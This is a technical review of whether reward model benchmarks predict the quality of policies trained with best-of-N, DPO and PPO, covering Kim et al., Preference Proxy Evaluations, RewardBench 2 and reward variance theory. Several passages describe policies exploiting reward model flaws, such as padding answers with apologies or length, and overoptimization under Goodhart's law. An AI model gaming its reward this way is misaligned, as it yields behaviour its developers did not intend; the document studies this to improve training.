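When responses were graded by whether their answers were correct, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for a Mistral policy fine-tuned on mathematics. It correlated with the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. Some of the correlation with best-of-64 on MATH500 is expected, because γ is calculated from best-of-N results on the same problems. PPO and a second test, taken from the Chinese college entrance exam, are more independent checks.

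Measuring γ takes over 500,000 inferences per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could replace it. The table shows how closely some of their benchmark designs tracked γ.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with γ, Mistral policy | r² with γ, Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
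| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from GPT-4o in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, from which a developer can learn almost nothing about γ. The correct solutions are human-written and average 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones are machine-written and average 407, so a reward model can do well by preferring short answers. A small OpenAssistant reward model chose the correct solution 95% of the time in this design. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, the same model chose correctly only 20% of the time, and the Mistral policy did worse with it than with any other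 reward model, under both best-of-64 and PPO. The first design recommendation is therefore to make correct and incorrect responses alike in everything except correctness.

Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing several responses per problem, drawn from many models. Going from one to three random incorrect responses raised r² from 0.82 to 0.92. Three restyled responses from a single model gave only 0.21, so variety matters more than count. With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 has an uncertainty interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.94. The data clearly distinguish the best designs from the one in the first row, but not from one another.

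### The warning about tuning a benchmark too closely

The designs that tracked γ best did not predict PPO results best. The clearest case is a test with three correct and three incorrect responses to each problem, scored in two ways. Strict accuracy gives a point only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one, while the alternative averages over all nine pairs. For the Mistral policy, strict accuracy tracked γ more closely (r² of 0.94 against 0.89) but predicted the PPO results less well (0.74 against 0.83).

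Kim and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law and advise using γ to check a benchmark, not as a target when designing one. They reason that best-of-N depends on the single top response being right, which strict accuracy rewards, whereas PPO depends on a steady signal across all responses. Since γ comes from best-of-N, a benchmark fitted closely to γ is also fitted to the requirements of best-of-N.

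The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. Only ten reward models had PPO results with the Mistral policy. Based on the published scores, the two figures become 0.79 and 0.83 if we exclude the process reward model that served as the gold model elsewhere in the study, so that one model accounts for more than half of the gap. For the Llama policy, with nine reward models, the figures are 0.78 and 0.82. The direction is the same each time, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

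### Random flips and real biases

Label flipping gives the experimenter a dial for reward model quality, but it produces a gentle kind of error. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 with probability P, and someone then flips a random share α of the labels. The new probability is

$$P' = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)P$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference shrinks to 74%. It stays above 50%, as every majority preference does when α is below one half, so enough data would still reveal the right order. More data doesn't correct a systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such bias pushes labels in a consistent direction, often for many annotators at once, so the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. The policy can then exploit it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned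 to score apologies highly. A policy can always exploit this by adding another apology, which is easier than finding and repeating thousands of unrelated errors.

Random flips also barely lower accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing a quarter of the labels lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained smaller reward models on flipped labels and found that flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point. Which pairs were flipped mattered far more. With 30% of labels flipped, one model reversed 23% of its preferences when the flips were on the clearest pairs and 40% when they were on the closest ones. Real annotators presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so uniform flipping understates the damage from a given error rate.

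Wu's results also make random and systematic error harder to separate. As the share of flipped labels rose, the reward model relied more on length. After training with half the labels flipped, its scores correlated with response length at 0.39, up from 0.16. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have learned similar biases, which would help to explain why their gold scores sometimes fell, contrary to the noise theory. Whether a systematic error matters in a long run depends on whether the policy can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for mathematics and code, finds that errors a policy can't turn into reward behave much like noise.

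Wen and colleagues also produced reward models in two other ways, which they tested only with best-of-N. In one group they varied the base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in the other they varied the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted regret much less well in the second group. This may be due to range restriction, since the reward models in that group, like those on a developer's shortlist, had very similar accuracy.

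### Short distances and small differences

Both studies took best-of-N to only about 6 nats of KL divergence. The PPO runs may have gone further, but neither paper reports their KL divergence, so nobody can place them on Gao and colleagues' curves. Kim and colleagues' PPO runs were probably mild. They made two passes over 30,000 problems with a KL penalty and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the resulting Mistral policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of MATH500. With best-of-64, the same policy solved between 26.2% and 56.2%, depending on the reward model. One process reward model beat a general-purpose one by 56.2% to 46.0% under best-of-64, but the two tied at 29.4% under PPO. A single score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the PPO range is about two standard errors wide. These runs would not have revealed a reward model flaw that appears only after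 long optimization.

These correlations therefore shouldn't guide a large run. The 0.61 for PPO depends on how much the flipping made the reward models differ, on a gold model that shares their base, and on an unknown distance from the starting policy. The 0.94 for the best benchmark design comes from 14 reward models on school mathematics. Kim et al. also extended the design to code and safety, using best-of-16 and nine reward models. It beat the existing benchmarks in both, but its r² for safety was not significant.

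The finding that accuracy alone is insufficient is better supported, because a few counterexamples are enough to establish it. Wen and colleagues found theirs among reward models that shared a base model, a dataset and a simple source of error, where policy quality should have been easy to predict from accuracy. The finding also holds for reward models closer to production. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models at several sizes, used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores generally tracked policy quality, but a higher score did not always give a better policy, and how easily the policy could exploit a reward model mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter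 one.

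## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models graded by human votes

Wen et al. graded their policies with other reward models, and Kim et al. graded theirs mostly against the correct answers to mathematics problems. Frick et al. at UC Berkeley used human votes. In September 2024 they put nine policies, each trained with a different reward model, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users read two anonymous models' answers to a question and vote for the better one. To find out which offline metrics predict these votes, they collected the metrics in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

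### Nine training sets from the same responses

The experiment used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and every reward model scored the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring response was the chosen one in a pair, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn place in that model's ranking. All nine reward models shared the same draw, so if it was fifth place, the rejected response for each model was the one it ranked fifth.

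Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of 8,000 pairs with offline DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, π the policy in training, π_ref the starting policy and σ the logistic function. The loss falls when the policy makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward model's scores appear nowhere in it, and only their order affects the pairs. Two reward models that rank the 16 responses identically therefore produce the same training set, even if one gives the best response a tiny lead and the other a huge one. In PPO, the size of the lead matters too.

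Preference Proxy Evaluations put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena together with three unmodified Llama models. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes, which gave each model about 2,000 comparisons. Users did not learn which models they were judging until they had voted.

### Four clear improvements and four policies that gained nothing

The table lists the Arena scores from a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes. The last two columns show two of PPE's offline metrics, both measured on 16,038 earlier Arena votes comparing 20 strong language models. Accuracy is the share of those votes on which the reward model preferred the same response as the voter. The rank correlation compares the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the voters' ranking.

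| Reward model | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| *None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
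| Skywork-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

On the Arena's scale, a lead of Δ points means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), so the 44 points between the best and the worst policy mean that the best one wins 56% of their comparisons. This lead is nearly as large as the 50 points between the untrained 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of the same Llama model, the larger of which scored 1228. Training the smaller version with the best reward model closed about three quarters of the gap between the two sizes.

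The votes separate the top four policies from the bottom four, since the intervals of the two groups do not overlap, but they don't establish an order within either group. The intervals of the bottom four overlap with the untrained model's, so the votes don't show that training with those four reward models made the model better or worse.

Larger reward models did not reliably score higher. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version. Interconnects' *rlhf roundup 2024* (2024) describes a similarly disappointing result with PPO, in which using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy raised some benchmark scores but not others.

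Frick and colleagues also checked whether voters were just rewarding long answers and heavy formatting. Adjusting the scores for length and markdown shrank the best policy's lead over the untrained model from 38 points to 32 and left the same four policies at the bottom, so these features explain only a small part of the result.

### What predicted the votes

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores best. PPE also uses five tests with checkable solutions to measure whether a reward model prefers a language model's correct answers to its incorrect ones. These measurements predicted the scores less well on average, though accuracy on the mathematics test did nearly as well as accuracy on human preferences.

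The rank correlations with the voters' ranking of the 20 language models predicted almost nothing. Skywork-27B, the clearest case, ranked the 20 models better than the other eight reward models did but agreed with individual voters least often. Each of the 20 models appeared in roughly 1,600 comparisons, and over that many, even a reward model that is right only slightly more often than chance can put the models in order. Frick and colleagues suggest that aggregate metrics like rank correlation are too coarse. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by the group that runs Chatbot Arena, recommends accuracy for choosing a training signal and rank correlation for choosing an automatic judge. The recommendation fits the experiment, in which a reward model had to compare 16 responses by the same language model rather than tell a strong model from a weak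 one.

A reward model's weakest category also predicted the votes better than its average. Frick and colleagues put the accuracies for six categories of prompts, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, on a common scale. When they scored each reward model by an accuracy near the bottom of its range, the correlation with the Arena scores reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak. This may well be true of online training, but it doesn't easily explain their result, because their policies had no chance to look for weak categories. A simpler explanation is that a reward model with one bad category mislabels many of the training pairs from that category.

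### How much nine reward models can establish

The headline correlation between PPE and the Arena scores is 0.77. With nine reward models, Fisher's formula gives it a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95. More votes would hardly narrow this interval. The standard error of an Arena score is about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so noise in the votes would lower a perfect metric's correlation only to about 0.96. A much narrower interval would require more reward models. Frick and colleagues also trained only one policy for each reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

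The interval also doesn't account for the number of metrics tried. Preference Proxy Evaluations reports 74 correlations, covering seven metrics on seven categories of human preferences and five metrics on five correctness tests. If all 74 measures were useless and independent, the highest correlation with nine reward models would still be about 0.75 by chance. The real metrics overlap heavily, so the maximum expected by chance is lower, about 0.56 if they amount to ten independent ones. The correlation also depends on the category. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.71 for accuracy on all prompts and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts alone.

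Much of the correlation depends on the two Athene reward models, which rank first and second in both accuracy and votes. Without them, the correlation for accuracy on all prompts drops from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval of −0.60 to 0.85. Among the other seven, OffsetBias-8B had the second-lowest accuracy but produced the second-best policy. Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on Athene. This can't have influenced blind votes, but it makes a replication with other reward models more valuable. The setup also favored the metric, because the accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. A developer whose users ask different questions should expect a weaker correlation.

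### The negative correlation with RewardBench

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so the reward models that did better on the most widely used benchmark tended to produce worse policies. Wen and colleagues had found a clearly positive correlation with the same benchmark, but their reward models differed far more in quality. Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Their sample therefore covered a restricted range of RewardBench scores.

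Range restriction alone doesn't normally make a correlation negative, but chance can. If RewardBench scores were unrelated to policy quality, samples of nine reward models would produce correlations between −0.67 and 0.67 about 95% of the time.

There is also a reason to expect little relationship among the top scorers. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) estimates that only about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. A reward model that scores close to 95% may be better than its rivals or may just have been lucky on a few examples, and according to the post, optimizing further for the benchmark is likely to be counterproductive. Small differences in RewardBench scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing among the leaders. The results for the nine reward models provide no evidence against using the benchmark to weed out bad ones.

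### Why offline DPO is a weak test of exploitation

Human grading avoids the errors that a gold reward model can share with a proxy. The training method is the experiment's larger weakness as evidence on whether small-scale results hold for frontier-scale training.

The reward model from the previous section had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. In offline DPO, it can favour an apologetic response only if the starting policy wrote one among its 16 attempts. The policy then learns to apologize somewhat more often. It may start to write three apologies in a row, but the reward model never scores that response, so nothing reinforces the habit. In PPO, the reward model would score the triple apology, probably highly, and the next update would make it more likely. A reward model with this flaw could therefore do well in the Berkeley experiment and still ruin a long PPO run.

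The training was also short, with 125 updates for one pass over 8,000 pairs in batches of 64. Each chosen response is only the best of 16, so the training data stay close to the starting policy. DPO can move the policy further from its starting point, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that it can overoptimize, but the training never involves searching for responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the base model and algorithm they used. They add that metrics that mattered little here, such as how far the selected response's quality drops as candidates are added, may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

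*CroCo* (2026) includes a small direct comparison of the two kinds of training. It used the same Skywork reward model to train EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, with offline and with online DPO, and measured the average change on Danish tasks. The offline version gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain. The online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model throughout and fluctuated more. *CroCo* attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy amplifies the reward model's biases, but instability in online training could also explain it. The comparison covers only one reward model and one policy.

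### PPO with four of the same reward models

No published study appears to have repeated the human voting with online reinforcement learning or a larger policy. Malik and colleagues later ran PPO with 17 reward models, but again on an 8-billion-parameter policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports reinforcement learning with 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies, graded with automatic benchmarks.

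*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the Berkeley experiment. It introduces POLAR, a new kind of reward model that compares each response with a reference answer, and uses several existing reward models as baselines in PPO training. Four of these baselines had been in the Berkeley experiment, and one of the policies was the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The PPO runs used 1.25 million prompts, about 150 times as many as the Berkeley DPO runs. Dou and colleagues averaged the results over several random seeds and graded the policies on 20 benchmarks. The table shows two of them, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which both measure general instruction following.

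| Reward model | Human votes, DPO, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, PPO, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval, PPO, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, PPO, Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard, PPO, Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-8B | 1176 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 72.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 37.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| *None (untrained policy)* | 1178 | 42.3 | 23.7 | 56.7 | 77.8 |

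For the Llama policy, Arena-Hard results agree with the human votes. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scores highest, and the other three score below the starting policy. AlpacaEval ranks the same four policies in the opposite order, and all of them score about twice as high as the starting policy. Whether the Berkeley ranking held after the change to PPO therefore depends on which benchmark a developer trusts, and with only four reward models, either pattern could be chance.

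PPO also hurt performance in ways that chat votes might not reveal. Training with InternLM2-7B, the best of the four according to the voters, lowered the Llama policy's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 71 to 54.

The results for Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, agree less with the Berkeley ranking. On Arena-Hard, InternLM2-7B drops from first place with the Llama policy to last with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The change of model family is a more likely explanation than policy size, because InternLM2-7B is also last with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, which is slightly smaller than the Llama one.

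Within the Qwen family, the small runs predicted the large ones well. Dou and colleagues tested seven reward models, including two of their own, on both policy sizes, and their order by average score over the 20 benchmarks was the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters. InternLM2-7B produced no gain at either size and POLAR-7B produced a gain of about 6 points at both, but the gains from the other five were 24% to 37% smaller on the larger policy. A run on the larger policy took three times as many GPU-hours. For a developer planning PPO on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a few PPO runs on the 7-billion-parameter model would have been a much better guide than 12,190 human votes on Llama policies trained with DPO.

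## RewardBench 2: 17 reward models used in PPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy

The Berkeley votes and Dou and colleagues' PPO runs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, offers a closer comparison. They used the same 17 reward models for best-of-N and for PPO, with the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. This is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example conversations, before any preference training. Malik and colleagues trained all 17 reward models themselves, so they knew each one's base model, data and settings.

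### Choosing among 16 responses

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus), a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random scores would give 25% accuracy. In the focus domain, the incorrect responses answer a slightly different question. The sixth domain, ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests later used to evaluate the policies.

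In the first validation study, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91, but it assumes the models are independent, and many of them are related. The wide range of quality among the models also raises the correlation.

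Malik and colleagues chose a weak policy on purpose. They had tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these answered so many prompts correctly that the reward models had little to choose between. With the stronger policies, a reward model's results on one test no longer correlated with its results on another. Using a weak policy was a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but it means the 0.87 result applies only to policies that often fail. With a frontier policy, the prompts would have to be much harder for the choice of reward model to visibly affect best-of-16 results.

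### Flat results from PPO

In the second study, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a copy of the policy against each of the 17 reward models, with a KL penalty of 0.05 and prompts from Tulu 3's preference dataset. They then averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

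| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data that include the Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, deliberately flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

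The nine reward models in the first row share the policy's base model and training prompts. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. In a linear fit to the nine results, policy score falls by 0.2 points for every ten-point increase in benchmark score, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 0.4. Two of the nine have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and presumably differ only in their random seeds. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so repeating the same training can apparently produce a difference of 0.8 points, most of the 1.2-point range.

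Low benchmark scores predicted poor PPO results. The reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged. But this evidence comes from three reward models that the researchers corrupted on purpose. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO average, calculated from the published results, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models and 0.21 without the worst of these three.

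The PPO averages come from each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, not its last. This slightly favors PPO in the comparison with DPO, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a run had ten equally good checkpoints and each score had a standard error of half a point, the highest would be about 0.8 points too high, which is more than the 0.4 points by which the top PPO policy beat DPO.

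### High scores, poor policies

The reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the policy's 16 responses, but in PPO they produced three of the worst policies. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, which scored 72.6, improved the policy by 0.4 points, while the matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6.

Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on Tulu 3 8B SFT and two on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all with the same combined dataset, learning rate and number of epochs. The policy trained with the first averaged 60.4, and those trained with the other two averaged 54.5 and 55.8. Differences in data or settings can't explain this gap. The two base models are closely related, since both derive from Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment included no reward models from other families, because PPO is complicated to implement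 when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers.

RewardBench 2 repeated the runs with the mismatched reward models at a weaker KL penalty, 0.0325, and the gap remained. The gap was therefore probably not just due to the original penalty holding these policies back. The check can't rule out that the policies were exploiting their reward models, since a weaker penalty would make that worse. A stronger penalty would have tested for exploitation better.

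The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data are a less convincing case of mismatch. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker PPO results to training prompts that differ from the ones used in PPO. But the two models also did worse at best-of-16 than most of the matched ones, so they may be weaker reward models whose benchmark scores are too high. On the same base model, the best reward model trained on Skywork data scored 22 points higher on focus than the best one trained on Tulu data, but 11 points lower on factuality. Factuality scores correlated more closely with best-of-16 results than scores in any other domain, including focus. The Skywork dataset is also less than a third the size of the Tulu one.

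Other benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. Without the three corrupted reward models, the correlation with the PPO average is −0.72 for RewardBench 2, −0.81 for the original RewardBench and −0.72 for RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses. Accuracy on human preferences, the metric that best predicted the Berkeley votes, has a correlation of −0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 reward models. The negative signs depend on which reward models were in the sample, since the five mismatched ones happen to score well. Scores on the benchmarks are also closely correlated with one another, so these figures don't independently confirm the result.

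A developer who relied on best-of-16 would have made the same mistake, even though it measures results directly on the right policy. Among the nine matched reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO averages have a correlation of −0.11. Scale does not explain this failure, because both studies used the same policy and reward models, with similar grading tests. Developers designing a small study to guide a large PPO run should therefore make sure it uses PPO before they consider the size of the policy.

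### What could cause the base-model effect

A reward model that picks the policy's best responses at the start of training may still score its later responses poorly. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family. Over a PPO run, this bias could make a Tulu policy's responses more like Llama's without making them better. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

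PPO's critic, which estimates the expected score, is another possible cause. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, whose PPO settings Malik and colleagues followed, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. If Malik and colleagues also did this, PPO runs with a reward model based on Llama Instruct had a critic based on Llama Instruct too. Poor estimates from the critic might then have harmed the policy even when the reward model's scores were good. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training became severely unstable in a different setting where the critic learned too slowly.

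GRPO has no critic, so if the critic caused the damage, the mismatch effect might disappear in a large GRPO run. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* used GRPO on the same Tulu policy, with reward models built on various base models, and its own benchmark still predicted the outcomes well. However, its tests were multilingual, and the study was not designed to isolate the effect of the base model.

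Accuracy isn't a reliable guide to policy improvement in training without a critic either. Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Their gold standard was another reward model, so errors it shared with the tested models may have affected the result. The most direct test would be to repeat the training with Malik and colleagues' three Llama-based reward models, using GRPO.

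### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a new reward model within their own workflow, using the training data and settings of the top model on a leaderboard, rather than download that model. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch takes 64 GPU-hours, compared with 768 for a PPO run.

The results support retraining the reward model on the policy's own base model, but they give much less support for choosing the training recipe by its benchmark score. The best PPO policy scored 60.7. Its reward model shared the policy's base model and scored only 55.5 on the benchmark, after training with a learning rate that lowered benchmark scores in the team's comparisons.

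A frontier developer would probably retrain the reward model anyway, since its policies usually have their own lineage and tokenizer. It is harder to know whether the best recipe for a small reward model is also the best for a large one. Malik and colleagues have some encouraging evidence on this. Training Tulu-based reward models on Tulu and Skywork data together, instead of Tulu data alone, raised their benchmark scores by 4.7 points at 8 billion parameters and by 6.0 points at 70 billion. The researchers did not train a larger policy to see whether it benefited.

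*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a counterexample, in which the benefit of extra data nearly disappeared with a larger reward model. Adding preference datasets until there was four times as much data raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but a 70-billion-parameter one's only from 73.6 to 73.9. In best-of-16 sampling, the extra data improved results by 1.4 points with the smaller reward model and worsened them by 0.5 with the larger one. The paper suggests that the larger model had enough capacity to fit the noise in the added data.

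Policy training settings can also change with model size. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the model family used here, lists the KL penalty for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as 0.05 for the final 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A recipe therefore needs at least one test near the intended size, preferably one that includes training a policy.

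### Interchangeable reward models or insensitive runs

The flat PPO results could mean that any decent, well-matched reward model is good enough. PPO averages over many scores, so random mistakes partly cancel out. An earlier result in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also fits this reading. There, the same four reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters produced 13-billion-parameter policies with average scores between 61.6 and 62.8. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average.

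But a KL penalty can hide differences between reward models. In the same paper, 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on one dataset produced policies that scored only 0.6 points apart with suitable penalties. A weaker penalty hurt the policy trained with the smaller reward model much more. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, so longer runs might also separate the reward models.

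Averaging over many tests also hides differences. When the PPO prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both 70-billion-parameter reward models significantly improved the policy's accuracy on that test, in the best case from 46% to 62%. The smaller reward models didn't match these gains. Preference training barely changes some other abilities. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, all 14 preference datasets gave factual knowledge scores within about a point of one another, and including such a test in an average narrows the differences between the policies' scores.

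Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline in performance, which is the failure that matters most in a long run. A policy that rises to 60 and stays there gets the same score as one that rises to 60 and then falls to 50. A developer can also stop at the best checkpoint, but only with tests that detect the decline, and different tests may favor different stopping points. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes a three-epoch run in which accuracy on precise instructions peaked after half an epoch and accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one, while the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, kept rising to the end.

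Other studies have found differences between reward models that look equally good. In *R-Align*, label accuracies on one dataset were between 73% and 76%, too close to show which reward models gave better policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than a 7-billion-parameter one, though results on code differed by less than 1%.

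The plateau is therefore better evidence that these PPO runs were insensitive to differences between good reward models than that those models are interchangeable. A developer planning a similarly short run on an 8-billion-parameter policy can treat the nine matched reward models as equals, but a developer planning a much longer run can't. To test whether the models would still perform equally in longer runs, researchers could choose two with very different benchmark scores, train against each for five times as long with a weaker penalty, and grade every checkpoint. At Malik and colleagues' GPU time per run, this would take about 7,700 GPU-hours, less than the 13,000 they used for the original 17 runs.

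## Razin et al.: why the best reward model depends on the policy

An accurate reward model can train a policy poorly even without a mismatched base model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Malik and colleagues cite, proves more generally that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy writes. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so a ranking of reward models found with a small policy may not hold for a large one.

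### Reward variance

Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over the current policy's own responses to a prompt x:

$$\text{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

Here π is the policy, r(x,y) is the score of response y, and r̄(x) is the average score. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

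Doubling every score would quadruple the variance, so comparing reward models requires a common scale. Razin and colleagues draw 10 responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, then shift and rescale each reward model's 5,000 scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy because it controls only its responses.

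### Why a small spread slows training

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO estimate the direction in which the average score rises fastest:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The term ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that makes response y more likely. These changes average to zero over the policy's own responses because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Subtracting the average score from each response's score therefore leaves the gradient the same, which gives the second form. If every response scores close to the average, every term in the second form is small.

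For responses of up to L tokens, the norm of ∇log π(y) is at most 2LJ, where J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The gradient's norm is therefore at most 2LJ times the square root of the reward variance. Razin and colleagues treat outlying scores separately and get a looser bound that uses the cube root of the variance, but it also implies that the gradient is small when the variance is low.

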